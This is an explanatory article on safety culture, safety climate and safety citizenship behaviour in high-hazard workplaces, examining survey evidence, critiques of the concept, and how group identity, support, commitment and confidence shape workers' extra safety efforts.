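# Safety culture and safety citizenship in organisations, and how social identity shapes them

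## What are safety culture, safety citizenship and social identity?

Safety culture is the set of values, assumptions and habits about safety that members of an organisation share. Safety citizenship is what members voluntarily do for safety beyond what their jobs require, such as reporting a hazard or arguing for a better procedure. Researchers have studied both mostly in industries where a mistake can kill people, such as nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil, construction and medicine. Social identity, an idea from social psychology, is the part of a person's self-concept that comes from belonging to a group. It offers an explanation of why crews working under the same written rules can treat safety quite differently.

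A technician at a chemical plant is on her way to recalibrate a pressure sensor when she sees fluid leaking from another crew's pump. Nothing in her job description covers that pump. She goes on to the sensor, fills in the permit and follows the calibration procedure. This is safety compliance, which means following the safety rules and procedures that a job requires. If she also calls the control room about the pump, or stands by it to keep others away until somebody comes, she has gone beyond compliance into safety citizenship. The call is an example of safety voice, the part of citizenship that consists of raising concerns with people who could act on them.

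She may also say nothing. Perhaps she doubts that the leak is serious, or remembers that the last person who rang about another crew's equipment got a curt answer. Her silence breaks no rule, and the day's permits would look the same to an auditor whether or not she phoned. An organisation with excellent compliance records may therefore still know little about its own hazards.

### How "safety culture" entered use

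The term "safety culture" became current after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident and, by its own account, introduced the term in its summary report that year. The group returned to it in 1988. By then, use of the term was growing faster than agreement on its meaning, so the group devoted a whole report to it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

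The group chose those words to cover structures as well as attitudes. Managers provide a framework of clear responsibilities, enough trained staff, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. Individuals respond with a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before starting a task, they ask themselves whether they understand it, whether anything about the circumstances is unusual, and what could go wrong. The experts held that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically, as the technician would if she completed her permit without looking at the pump.

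They also expected plant managers to reply, "But this is what we do already", so the IAEA report includes long lists of questions that an organisation can use to examine itself. One is whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available. Another is whether their peers, as well as their managers, respect a good attitude to safety. This second question already concerns the group around the individual, though the report has no theory of how that group influences the individual.

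The definition describes only a good culture, so a plant with careless habits has no safety culture rather than a poor one, which has caused confusion ever since. Later researchers have mostly preferred a neutral sense, in which every organisation has some shared way of treating safety, good or bad. In 2000 Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, described three layers of safety culture: unspoken assumptions at the core, values around them, and visible behaviour and objects, such as routines and signs, on the surface. No definition is generally accepted. The IAEA has kept its own but widened it. The 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, refers to "protection and safety" instead of nuclear plant safety, so it suits a hospital's radiotherapy department as well as a reactor.

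### Culture and climate

Assumptions are hard to observe, and members may not know that they hold them, so researchers have usually measured safety climate instead. Safety climate is members' shared perception of how much priority safety really gets. Dov Zohar first formally defined it in 1980, before the Chernobyl disaster, in a study of 20 Israeli factories (Judge, Mosher and Simpson, *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*). He described it as a "molar and unified set of cognitions" that workers hold about the safety aspects of their organisation (quoted in Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016, *Safety Climate in Organizations*). "Molar" means taken as a whole. Workers combine what they see of policies, procedures and daily practice into one overall impression. For example, a worker who is told that safety comes first, but then sees a supervisor allow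 a skipped inspection, learns that safety has a lower priority in practice than in policy.

Griffin and Curcuruto compare a climate measurement to a snapshot. It records people's perceptions at one moment and gives some indication of the underlying culture, which changes more slowly. A new supervisor who always puts speed first could lower a crew's climate score within weeks while the wider company's assumptions stayed the same.

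The usual instrument is a questionnaire. NFA's *Nordic occupational safety climate questionnaire* (2019), from Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment, consists of fifty statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". NFA (2026) counts more than 950 studies that have used it, with over 140,000 respondents. Two of the statements are:

- "Management places safety before production"
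- "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time"

Agreement with the first item suggests a better climate, and agreement with the second suggests a worse one. A third item concerns whether fear of sanctions from management discourages employees from reporting near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The statements are about management or "we who work here", never about the respondent alone, because climate is a property of the group. For the same reason, an average is not enough. If half of a crew rates management four, the top mark, and the other half rates it one, the mean is 2.5, but the crew has no shared perception of management.

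Griffin and Curcuruto point out that many researchers use the term "safety culture" but measure it with a climate questionnaire. Most figures reported as safety culture are therefore climate scores. The questionnaires also differ in what they measure. Reviews have found more than fifty themes in them, and some, such as personal attitudes to risk, are not perceptions of the workplace. Management's commitment to safety is among the few themes that recur across questionnaires. Many studies have examined the separate question of whether better scores go with fewer accidents.

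### The six kinds of safety citizenship

The modern distinction between required and voluntary safety behaviour goes back to Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal, who in 2000 divided safety performance into compliance and participation. As *Personality and safety citizenship* (Laurent, Chmiel and Hansez, 2020) summarises their view, compliance covers the core activities that individuals must carry out to keep a workplace safe. Participation covers mostly voluntary acts, which may not directly make anybody safer but "help to develop an environment that supports safety".

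David Hofmann, Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Gerras called the voluntary part citizenship, and provided a scale to measure it, in *Climate as a moderator of the relationship between leader-member exchange* (2003). They borrowed the idea of organisational citizenship from management research, where it means useful work that the formal reward system does not recognise, and narrowed it to safety. They argued that employees whose supervisors treat them well feel they owe something in return and reciprocate by taking a broader view of their own jobs, and that what they add to the job depends on what their group seems to value. Consistent with this, the strength of the link between a good relationship with the supervisor and a broad view of one's safety role depended on the group's safety climate.

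The scale has 27 items in six dimensions, and respondents mark how often they do each thing. Curcuruto, Conchie and Griffin (2019), in *Safety citizenship behavior (SCB) in the workplace*, give an example of each:

| Dimension | What it covers | Sample item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | Supporting colleagues in working safely | "helping others with safety related responsibilities" | 6 |
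| Stewardship | Protecting others from danger | "taking action to protect other members of the group in risky situations" | 5 |
| Whistleblowing | Reporting people who break safety rules | "reporting crew members who violate safety procedure" | 5 |
| Civic virtue | Keeping up with the organisation's safety affairs | "keeping informed of changes in safety policies and procedures" | 3 |
| Voice | Raising concerns and suggestions | "raising safety concerns during planning sessions" | 4 |
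| Initiating change | Trying to improve how the work is done | "trying to change the way the job is done to make it safer" | 4 |

The technician who stood guard by the leaking pump was practising stewardship, and her call to the control room was an example of voice. Later proposing a monthly check of all such joints would be initiating change. "Whistleblowing" is too strong a word for the sample item, which is about reporting a crew member rather than going to the press.

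The original article gave no statistics on how well the scale measures what it should. Curcuruto and colleagues provided some, using data from 1,065 workers at four industrial sites in Italy, Russia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The six dimensions fell into the same two groups in all four countries. Helping, stewardship, civic virtue and whistleblowing were grouped as affiliative behaviours, which strengthen cooperation and maintain existing arrangements. Voice and initiating change were grouped as challenging behaviours, which are intended to change those arrangements.

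Whistleblowing seems odd among the friendly behaviours, and Stacey Conchie's 2013 study classed it instead as a form of challenge that protects the organisation. The classification depends on whether the behaviour is judged against the organisation's rules or the work group's. A technician who reports a crewmate for skipping a step upholds the company's rules but may well break the crew's. Laurent and colleagues had a similar difficulty sorting the 27 items by whether they benefit individuals or the organisation. They classified an item only if the answers of 536 water-company employees showed a clear statistical pattern and at least four of six independent raters agreed with it. Fifteen items passed, none of them from voice or whistleblowing. Two crews with the same total citizenship score may therefore differ greatly in their willingness to challenge anybody.

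The word "voluntary" also needs care. The IAEA expects everyone at a nuclear plant to report problems and suggest safety initiatives, and other employers make reporting a duty of the job. The same report may therefore count as compliance at one site and citizenship at another, which complicates any comparison between industries. Motives are also mixed. Didla, Mearns and Flin (2009), in *Safety citizenship behaviour*, interviewed 24 supervisory-level employees of an oil and gas organisation about why people make the extra effort. The influences included a positive safety culture and self-preservation.

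### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations do hazardous, complex work with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and the standard examples include aircraft carriers and some emergency departments. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two American organisation theorists, described five hallmarks of them in 2001:

- Preoccupation with failure: members treat a small fault or a near miss as a possible sign of something larger.
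- Reluctance to simplify: when an explanation comes easily, they go on looking for details that do not fit it.
- Sensitivity to operations: people at every level keep track of what is happening in the actual work, and not only of what the plan foresaw.
- Commitment to resilience: the organisation expects some errors to get through and trains its people to contain them and recover.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

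Good individuals are not enough to achieve any of this. In *The Two-Stage Social Identity Model of High-Reliability Organisations*, Haslam, Jetten and colleagues (2021) retell a case that Weick and Karlene Roberts analysed in 1993. Three planes flying at night from an aircraft carrier developed technical failures and came back to land. Two landed safely, but the third, worth $38 million, crashed into the sea. Weick and Roberts examined how people worked together rather than looking for a pilot or controller who had blundered. They argued that people became isolated from one another as the problems mounted, and that each then understood less of what was going on.

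Weick and Sutcliffe's list describes organisations that already had good records, so it cannot by itself show that a company will have fewer accidents if it copies the hallmarks. Haslam and colleagues also object that this literature gives a good idea of what belongs in a safety manual but little idea of how to get anyone to engage with it. Their answer starts from social identity.

### From "I" to "we"

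Henri Tajfel and John Turner, social psychologists at the University of Bristol, set out social identity theory in 1979. The theory drew on earlier experiments in which Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into two groups on trivial grounds, such as a supposed preference for one of two abstract painters. Each boy then divided small sums of money between anonymous members of both groups, but could not award any to himself. The boys favoured their own group, and often gave it less money than they could have if that widened its lead over the other. Tajfel and Turner argued that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others.

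Turner went on to develop self-categorisation theory to explain an earlier step, how a person comes to think as a group member. He proposed that the person's self-perception shifts from "me" to "we". A group norm is what members of a group usually do, or believe that a member ought to do. According to the theory, people adopt a norm in three steps. The technician first classes herself as one of the maintenance crew. She then forms a picture of the typical member from what her crewmates do and how they differ from other groups, such as the operators. Finally, she applies that picture to herself, so that "we don't walk past a leak" becomes "I don't walk past a leak", and she sees the norm as part of who she is. If the theory is right, she should follow the norm even when nobody is watching, which is harder to achieve by threatening a penalty.

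A modest claim about social identity is that the more people identify with a group, the more closely they conform to its values and norms. Haslam and colleagues go further, claiming that once a group identity is salient (active in a person's mind), people no longer face a choice between working for the group and working for themselves. That is surely too strong for any real crew. Conforming to a group's norms also doesn't necessarily make work safer, since a crew that prides itself on finishing early passes on that norm in the same way. This is why Haslam and colleagues treat sharing an identity and giving it a safe content as two separate stages.

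Everyone belongs to several groups at once. The technician is a member of a crew, a trade, a plant and a company, and their norms may differ. Turner, working with Penelope Oakes and others, proposed that which identity becomes salient depends on accessibility and fit. Accessibility is how readily an identity comes to mind, because of habit, its importance to the person, or her current goal. If the technician has spent twenty years in her trade and the company bought the plant last spring, her identity as a member of the trade will usually come to mind first.

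Fit is how well a division into groups matches what the person sees in front of her. Part of it is a matter of comparison, and Turner expressed this part as a ratio:

meta-contrast ratio = average difference between members and outsiders ÷ average difference among members

The higher the ratio, the more readily people see the members as a group. In an invented example, two technicians and two operators rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to delay a start-up for an inspection. The technicians answer 7 and 8, and the operators 3 and 4. The average gap between the pairs is 4 and the gap within each pair is 1, so the ratio is 4, and the technicians think of themselves as maintenance staff. Then two visitors from head office bring up a budget cut. The technicians rate it 1 and 2, as do the operators, and both visitors rate it 9. The ratio for technicians against operators is now 0.5, while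 the ratio for the four plant workers against the visitors is about 11. All four now think of themselves as plant staff because the situation invites a different comparison, although their loyalties haven't changed.

The other part of fit is content, which means that the differences have to match what people expect of the groups. If the technicians had wanted to skip the inspection, "maintenance" would have been a poor explanation of the quarrel, and she would have been less likely to see it in those terms.

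### What a survey at one point in time can show

Most of the evidence on culture, citizenship and identity comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which each person answers a questionnaire once. Some are very large, such as the one behind *The Brief Norwegian Safety Climate Inventory (Brief NORSCI)* (2015), which uses answers from 8,066 randomly selected workers in Norway's offshore petroleum industry. These surveys can show how common a perception is, whether groups differ, and whether people who score high on one measure tend to score high on another. They can also count against a theory. If identification and citizenship were unrelated in a large and careful sample, the claim that one strongly promotes the other would look doubtful.

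If workers who see a good safety climate also report more safety citizenship, the correlation alone does not show why. The climate may encourage citizenship, workers who speak up and are listened to may come to think better of management, or a capable supervisor may be responsible for both.

The way people answer questionnaires is another source of error. Laurent and colleagues invited 774 employees of a Belgian pharmaceutical company, got 322 questionnaires back and could use 290. Respondents rated their own conscientiousness, motivation, knowledge and citizenship on the same occasion. Someone who likes to appear conscientious will rate themselves higher on all four, which creates a correlation that does not reflect what happens on the factory floor. The people who care least about safety may also be the least likely to return the questionnaire.

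Statistical models of intermediate steps need the most caution. *Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship through the lens of social identity* reports, from survey data on 1,427 air traffic workers, that two identity processes mediate the link between safety culture and safety behaviour. One of them is meta-identity, a person's perception of how strongly other members identify with the organisation. To mediate is to carry an effect from one thing to another. In the simplest linear case, where culture affects behaviour only through identity, the correlations obey a rule:

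r(culture, behaviour) = r(culture, identity) × r(identity, behaviour)

If the two values on the right are 0.5 and 0.4, the one on the left should be 0.2. But the same rule holds if behaviour shapes identity and identity shapes perceptions of the culture, or if identity causes both, so data that fit one of these three explanations fit them all. The researchers checked their model on part of the sample they had held back, a sound precaution against patterns that arise by chance. This check doesn't help establish which way the effects run, because the held-back answers are as ambiguous as the rest.

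In *Proactivity Toward Workplace Safety Improvement*, Curcuruto found that among 86 middle managers, safety initiative predicted objective improvement actions six months later, whereas safety compliance predicted monitoring actions. Because the outcome was measured later and did not depend on the managers' opinions of themselves, reversed causation and flattering self-reports are less likely explanations. A manager with a larger budget might still have scored higher at both dates. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign the supposed cause at random, which is much harder with a culture or an identity than with a drug.

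## Does a good safety culture change behaviour and prevent accidents?

Workers who see a good safety climate tend to follow more safety rules and do more for safety than the rules require. They also tend to have fewer accidents, but this link is weaker, and researchers disagree about its direction. The evidence comes mainly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, most of them based on climate questionnaires.

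In an influential 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologist Sharon Clarke found that safety climate had a correlation of about 0.4 with compliance, 0.5 with participation (which overlaps heavily with citizenship) and −0.2 with accidents. As a rough guide, if both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 would give a worker in the better half for climate about a 67% chance of being in the better half for participation. A correlation of −0.2 would give the same worker only about a 56% chance of being in the half with fewer accidents, where 50% would mean no link.

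In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues distinguished an individual worker's perception of the safety climate from the perception shared by a group. The two predicted safety behaviour about equally well, with correlations near 0.5. For accidents and injuries, the correlation was weaker than −0.2 for individual perceptions but nearly −0.4 for group perceptions, the strongest association of any factor they examined. This difference is unsurprising, because averaging a crew's answers removes much of the individual variation, and a worker's chance of injury depends partly on what the rest of the crew does.

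As late as 2004, Cooper and Phillips complained in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to demonstrate links between safety climate and safety performance. Later reviews, such as *Safety climate and culture* by Casey, Griffin and colleagues, treat the link as established and the field as mature.

Personality might explain some of the link between safety climate and behaviour. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) lists personality traits among the possible sources of climate perceptions, along with the job itself and relations with supervisors. A conscientious worker may think well of her managers and also wear her harness, without either causing the other. *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord) compared personality and climate perceptions as predictors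 of safety behaviour. Climate perceptions accounted for most of the explained variation, though agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism still added a substantial part. Personality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link.

### Why the link with injuries is weaker

Safety climate should be more weakly related to accidents than to behaviour. In a simple mediation model, where climate affects injuries only through what people do, the correlation between climate and injuries is the climate-behaviour correlation multiplied by the behaviour-injury correlation. If these were 0.5 and −0.3, climate would correlate only −0.15 with injuries. Injuries also have many other causes, such as worn equipment, bad weather and bad luck.

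Injuries are also rare, so injury counts are a noisy measure of danger. Suppose one crew averages one injury a year in the long run and another averages two. If the injuries occur independently, the safer crew will still record at least as many as the other in about 39% of years. A researcher with one year of records would often rank the crews wrongly, however good the questionnaire. Behaviour such as wearing eye protection happens every day, so it gives a much steadier measure.

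Under-reporting can also hide a real effect altogether. If a crew with a good climate has ten injuries and reports nine, while a crew with a poor climate has eighteen and reports half, both have nine recorded injuries. There is then no correlation between climate and recorded injuries, even though the second crew has nearly twice as many injuries. A climate in which people fear blame probably both causes injuries and discourages people from reporting them.

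These three points suggest that the injury correlations are too low. The behaviour correlations may be too high, because the same workers usually rate both the climate and their own conduct, often on the same form. Curcuruto, Lilleyman and colleagues note in *Promoting Safety Compliance and Citizenship Behaviors* (2026) that Christian and colleagues concluded this inflation was unlikely to be a major problem. In a 2005 study, Zohar and his colleague Gil Luria avoided the problem by having observers record how workers handled machines and materials and whether they used protective equipment. Climate predicted this observed behaviour too, and the company-wide climate affected it only through the climate that supervisors created in each group. But they observed only compliance. Citizenship is harder to observe, since someone could stand on a factory floor for a week without seeing anyone challenge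 a supervisor, and most of what researchers know about it comes from what people report about themselves.

### Do accidents lower the climate score?

Some studies measure safety climate and then count injuries over the following year, while others count injuries from the year before. Beus and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, point out that researchers have often used past injuries to test whether climate affects injuries. Such a study can support the claim that climate prevents injuries only if climate hardly changed between the injuries and the survey, and it may well have changed. Someone who has just seen a workmate lose a finger in an unguarded machine is likely to rate "management places safety before production" lower than she did last year.

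Clarke had already compared the two designs and found a more consistent link in studies that counted accidents after measuring climate, which favours the view that a good climate prevents accidents. Beus and colleagues found that, for the climate of whole organisations, injuries predicted later climate somewhat better than climate predicted later injuries. Climate still predicted later injuries, so their finding doesn't refute that view. But treating a correlation from a backward-looking study as the benefit of a good climate probably counts some of the damage that accidents do to morale.

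Counting injuries after measuring safety climate doesn't fully solve the problem either, because dangerous sites tend to stay dangerous. In a group of plants, last year's injuries might have a correlation of −0.3 with this year's climate and 0.6 with next year's injuries. Even if climate had no effect, it would then have a correlation of −0.18 with next year's injuries, because both are related to last year's injuries. That is close to the size of the effects in the meta-analyses.

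Repeated measurements can show whether safety climate predicts later changes in behaviour and accidents. Neal and Griffin (2006) found that a positive climate came before a rise in people's motivation to work safely, which in turn came before safer behaviour. Improvements in behaviour went with fewer accidents. The behaviour was self-reported, but the order of events fits the idea that climate influences behaviour. Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, draw on the chemical processing industry to argue that climate should be both a leading indicator, which warns of future incidents, and a lagging one, which reflects past incidents. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence as a whole. A low climate score just after an accident therefore can't be taken as independent confirmation of trouble at a site, because the accident may have lowered the score.

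### Six dimensions of culture in air traffic management

European air traffic management has one of the largest programmes for measuring safety culture. A collision at Milan's Linate airport in 2001 and another over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, which killed 71 people, exposed serious weaknesses in the safety culture of European air traffic providers. EUROCONTROL, which manages the European network, responded in 2003 with a programme to measure and improve it, according to *Measuring and improving safety culture in the aviation industry*, the London School of Economics' account of its own part in the work.

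The tool combines a questionnaire of 19 statements in six dimensions with workshops in which staff discuss the results and the reasons for them. Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015), in *Safety sans frontières*, liken culture to personality and climate to mood, and they chose to study culture because air traffic management depends on stable practices. The questionnaire alone is closer to a measure of climate, so the claim to measure culture depends a good deal on the workshops. The last two columns of the table give the average scores of operational staff in northern and southern Europe, out of a maximum of 5, where higher is better.

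| Dimension | What it covers | Sample statement | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | How far managers prioritise safety | "My manager takes action on the safety issues we raise" | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| Collaborating for safety | Group attitudes and joint activity | "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers" (reverse-scored) | 3.99 | 2.80 |
| Incident reporting | Whether staff believe that reporting is safe | "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged" | 4.08 | 2.26 |
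| Communication | How well staff are informed | "There is good communication up and down the organization about safety" | 3.93 | 2.42 |
| Colleague commitment to safety | Whether staff can rely on each other | "My colleagues are committed to safety" | 4.31 | 3.87 |
| Safety support | Resources and information | "We have sufficient staff to do our work safely" | 4.14 | 2.51 |

Between 2011 and 2013, 10,717 people at providers in 17 countries returned the questionnaire, an average response rate of 61%. Reader and colleagues analysed the answers of 5,176 operational staff (controllers, their supervisors and aeronautical information specialists) and 1,230 managers. Managers gave higher scores than operational staff on most dimensions. The researchers first wanted to know whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in every country, since translation can easily change a statement's meaning.

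The questionnaire passed part of the test. In all four regions of Europe, and among both managers and operational staff, its statements clustered into the same six dimensions and related to them with similar strength. A stricter requirement is that people with the same underlying view give the same marks wherever they live. Managers' answers came close to meeting it, but those of operational staff did not. Some of the gap between 4.08 and 2.26 on incident reporting may therefore come from how people in different countries use the scale, so ranking the countries would be unwise. It would also be unwise because a poor published score brings political pressure, which can tempt an organisation to disguise its problems or coach its staff to answer positively. The researchers kept the countries anonymous for this reason.

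The scores were lower in countries where, according to published national ratings, people are less comfortable with uncertainty or more willing to accept unequal power. The strongest of these country-level correlations, between discomfort with uncertainty and incident reporting, was −0.40. Scores for colleague commitment did not follow the general regional pattern. Operational staff in the south gave their managers 2.50 and their colleagues 3.87, so a low score for the organisation did not mean that people had lost confidence in their colleagues.

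The researchers collected no data on incidents or accidents, and they warn that a lower score doesn't make a country's air traffic control unsafe. The survey is therefore good evidence that such perceptions can be measured across an industry, but no evidence that they prevent collisions. LSE reports that one large provider, with more than 500,000 flights a year, had increases of up to 80% in incident reporting after it used the method, along with better information about errors. It is more likely that staff began reporting incidents they used to keep to themselves than that the provider became much more dangerous. However, LSE wrote its account to show the impact of its research and gives no comparison with providers that did not take part.

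### The case against the concept

Safety culture surveys can also have good results shortly before a serious incident. In 2004, a gas blowout on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, nearly became a catastrophe. The researcher Stian Antonsen later compared a safety culture survey from before the blowout with the investigation that followed. The survey had shown a healthy culture, but the investigators described something close to the opposite.

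There are two ways to read this. The survey may have been superficial and missed what the investigators found by talking to people at length. Or the investigators, who knew that there had been a blowout, may have gone looking for a bad culture and found one. Almost any organisation has skipped checks and unanswered complaints in its files, and after an accident they look like symptoms of a bad culture. If the second reading is right, "poor safety culture" is a label for organisations that have had accidents, and it can't explain those accidents because they are the main evidence for it. The Snorre case doesn't settle which reading is right, but both give some reason to doubt the concept.

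The second objection, made by Antonsen, is that safety culture research has paid too little attention to power, including conflict and who gets to define what counts as safe. When a company says it wants a better safety culture, it often means that workers should adopt management's values. Disagreement then looks like a fault in the workforce, even when workers are right, for example, to refuse a procedure that managers wrote without ever having done the job. Guldenmund has also doubted whether a questionnaire can reveal the unspoken assumptions at the core of a culture. Workers may tick "agree" only because they have learned that managers want that answer.

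In *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell (2025) argue that safety science should drop the term entirely. They object that researchers define safety culture by listing what it contains, and that the lists now include attitudes, rules, training, leadership and nearly everything else to do with safety. They argue that if the culture includes everything, the word adds nothing to "safety". Astronomers had the same problem with planets until they replaced their list of known planets with three criteria, which excluded Pluto but made clear what counted as a planet. Sherratt and colleagues doubt that safety culture will ever have such criteria. Some North American regulators have nevertheless begun to make a demonstrably good safety culture a condition of a licence to operate, despite how vague the concept is.

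The best reply is to concede that "safety culture" is a vague term but defend the measurements. Sherratt and colleagues would keep components such as safety climate and study how each relates to performance. A climate score taken before an accident can't be biased by knowledge of the accident, and the forward-looking studies would have found no link to later accidents if such scores were meaningless. Casey and colleagues propose treating climate as one part of a changing work system, in which perceptions of safety interact with the other parts. This approach at least helps to avoid blaming attitudes for problems caused by a shortage of staff.

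The criticism that safety culture is a tool of management is fair for many corporate campaigns but less so for the better questionnaires. Most statements in the air traffic survey ask staff to judge the organisation, and the results can be unflattering to management, as with the score of 2.50 for management commitment. How the results are used depends on who controls them. The criticism seems strongest against accident inquiries that conclude with "poor culture" and against licensing rules, which give organisations a motive to make their survey results look good. It is much weaker against a crew's shared perception of whether its supervisor will stop a job for a hazard, which is narrower than culture and has predicted injuries reasonably well.

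### Support, obligation and extra effort

The correlations don't explain why anyone would practise safety citizenship. Compliance has an obvious motive, because people who ignore the rules may lose their jobs, but nobody can easily punish a worker for failing to notice another crew's leak. Social exchange theory, which the sociologist Peter Blau set out in 1964, is the most developed explanation that doesn't rely on social identity. According to the theory, a person who does someone a favour expects something in return later, though neither side specifies what. Unlike an economic exchange, such as wages for hours on terms set by a contract, social exchange covers what the contract leaves open and depends on trust.

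According to this account, when the company running an offshore platform does something for its workers that it doesn't have to do, such as running a good health programme, they conclude that it cares about them. They then feel that they owe it something and reciprocate in the ways they can. On a platform, one of the most useful ways is to put extra effort into safety, such as by helping a tired colleague or reporting a corroded valve.

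In *Organisational support and safety outcomes in the oil and gas industry*, Mearns and Reader (2007) surveyed 703 workers on 18 installations in the British sector about how much support they perceived from the organisation, and how far supervisors and workmates supported their health. Workers who perceived more support from the organisation and their supervisors reported more safety citizenship, including intervening to help colleagues and reporting dangers. Only 35% of those invited replied, and people who feel well treated may be more likely both to respond and to describe themselves as helpful.

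Ten years later, Reader, Mearns and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational support for the workforce and employee safety citizenship behaviors*, improved on the first step by surveying both 820 workers on 22 installations and 30 of the medics who worked there. This let them take account of what the installations did for health as well as how workers felt about it. Workers on installations that did more were more likely to see the organisation as supportive, and those who saw it that way reported more commitment to it and more citizenship.

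Studying health programmes was a good choice. Safety training might increase hazard reports simply by teaching people to recognise hazards, but a programme on diet or fitness doesn't teach this, so goodwill is a more plausible link between it and hazard reports. A richer or better-run company might still provide both good health care and an easy reporting system, and 22 installations is a small sample for separating that explanation from goodwill. Both studies measured support and citizenship, and the later one also measured commitment, but the researchers inferred the sense of obligation without measuring it. Workers on a supportive installation might instead report hazards because they expect somebody to listen, not because they want to repay the support they have received.

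### Commitment, ownership and confidence

Safety citizenship covers very different acts, and a feeling that leads someone to protect a colleague may not lead her to challenge a procedure. Curcuruto and Griffin (2018), in *Prosocial and proactive "safety citizenship behaviour" (SCB)*, proposed affective commitment as the motive for the first kind of act and psychological ownership as the motive for the second. Affective commitment is emotional attachment to the organisation ("This organization means a lot to me emotionally"). It resembles organisational identification, but a person can be fond of a company without treating membership as part of who she is. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, in this case improving safety, which a worker might otherwise leave to the safety manager or the union.

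They surveyed 314 workers at four chemical plants in southern Europe, 74% of the workforce. The correlations came out much as they had expected:

| | Affective commitment | Psychological ownership | Organisational support for participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship (protecting others) | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Voice (raising concerns and ideas) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Commitment to the company was associated mainly with protecting people (stewardship), and ownership with speaking up (voice). If that holds elsewhere, a company that builds commitment will have workers who look after each other, but it may still hear little about what is wrong with its procedures. To hear more, it would have to give workers a real share in running safety. However, even the full model explained only 10% of the variation in stewardship and 8% in voice.

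The last column fits poorly with the exchange account, because organisational support had almost no correlation with either behaviour. Curcuruto and Griffin concluded that support works indirectly, by raising commitment and ownership. Multiplying the correlations along each path gives a rough check. Support had a correlation of 0.37 with commitment, and commitment had a correlation of 0.39 with stewardship. If commitment carried the whole effect, support and stewardship should therefore have a correlation of about 0.37 × 0.39 = 0.14. The actual figure was 0.05. Chance alone could produce a gap that large in a sample of 314 perhaps one time in twenty. Support might also reduce stewardship in another way, for instance if workers who trust the company's safety system feel less need to step in themselves. For voice, the predicted correlation through ownership is 0.21 × 0.35 = 0.07, and the actual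 figure was 0.08.

The difference from the offshore results may come from the kind of support. On the platforms, support meant care for workers' wellbeing, which could plausibly make them feel they owed something in return. Support at the chemical plants meant encouragement to take part in safety, with statements such as "Employees are encouraged to voice their safety concerns", and people may not feel indebted for being asked to do more. The same 314 workers also showed almost no link between their view of the team's climate and their own use of voice (0.03), far below Clarke's average of 0.5 for participation. One company's results can't overturn a meta-analysis, but an average like Clarke's can include workplaces where the climate is good and workers still don't speak up.

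People may also want to act but doubt that they can do it well. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can do what a situation requires. Curcuruto, Lilleyman and colleagues studied it using data from 728 workers at a tobacco plant in Saint Petersburg, who answered in early 2012, long before the article appeared. Workers who were more confident in managing risks and preventing hazards reported more compliance and more citizenship. The relationship between supervisor climate and citizenship was also stronger among more confident workers, with the slope increasing by 0.26 for each extra point of self-efficacy. There was no clear difference for compliance.

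This makes sense because putting on goggles when the supervisor insists takes little confidence, while telling an older colleague that he has isolated the wrong pump takes a lot, including confidence in one's own understanding of the pump. A company that relies on strict supervision may therefore see compliance rise without any increase in citizenship. The researchers suggest building confidence through practice in realistic scenarios and specific feedback. Their data can't show that either would work, because each worker answered only once, and people who often speak up may become confident as a result.

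All of these explanations start from an individual who feels indebted, attached, responsible or capable. Renecle, Curcuruto and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Safety in High-Risk Operations*, looked at the team instead. They studied mindful organising, their name for a team's collective practice of the five hallmarks of high-reliability organisations. Among chemical workers, teams that gave safety a higher priority showed more mindful organising, and members of teams that showed more of it reported more citizenship and compliance. On this account, a technician speaks up partly because her team discusses small faults every day, so mentioning another is ordinary and takes no special sense of debt to the company.

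## How does identifying with a group change what people do about safety?

People who identify strongly with a group tend to adopt its way of working, whether or not it is safe. In a maintenance team, identification should lead to more reports of small faults if members expect each other to report them, and fewer if they expect each other to keep quiet. An employee's loyalty to her group is therefore a poor predictor of how safely she works unless one also knows what the group expects of her.

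### From membership to behaviour

Suppose the technician's team at the chemical plant starts every shift by reviewing the previous day's small faults. The meeting makes her think of herself as a member of the team, and she learns there that a typical member mentions even a dripping seal. She adopts that standard, so when she finds a dripping seal an hour later, she calls the control room. If the shift had started with jokes about a colleague who reports everything, she might have learned by the same process to wipe the seal without reporting it.

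People also need a reason to copy their group, and uncertainty is one. A new employee rarely knows how much of the procedures manual her colleagues take seriously, so her best guide is how a typical member of the group behaves. She acts on what she infers, and becomes surer of it if her colleagues respond as she expected. If half the team isolate a pump before opening it and the other half don't, she can't tell what a typical member does and is likely to fall back on her own habits.

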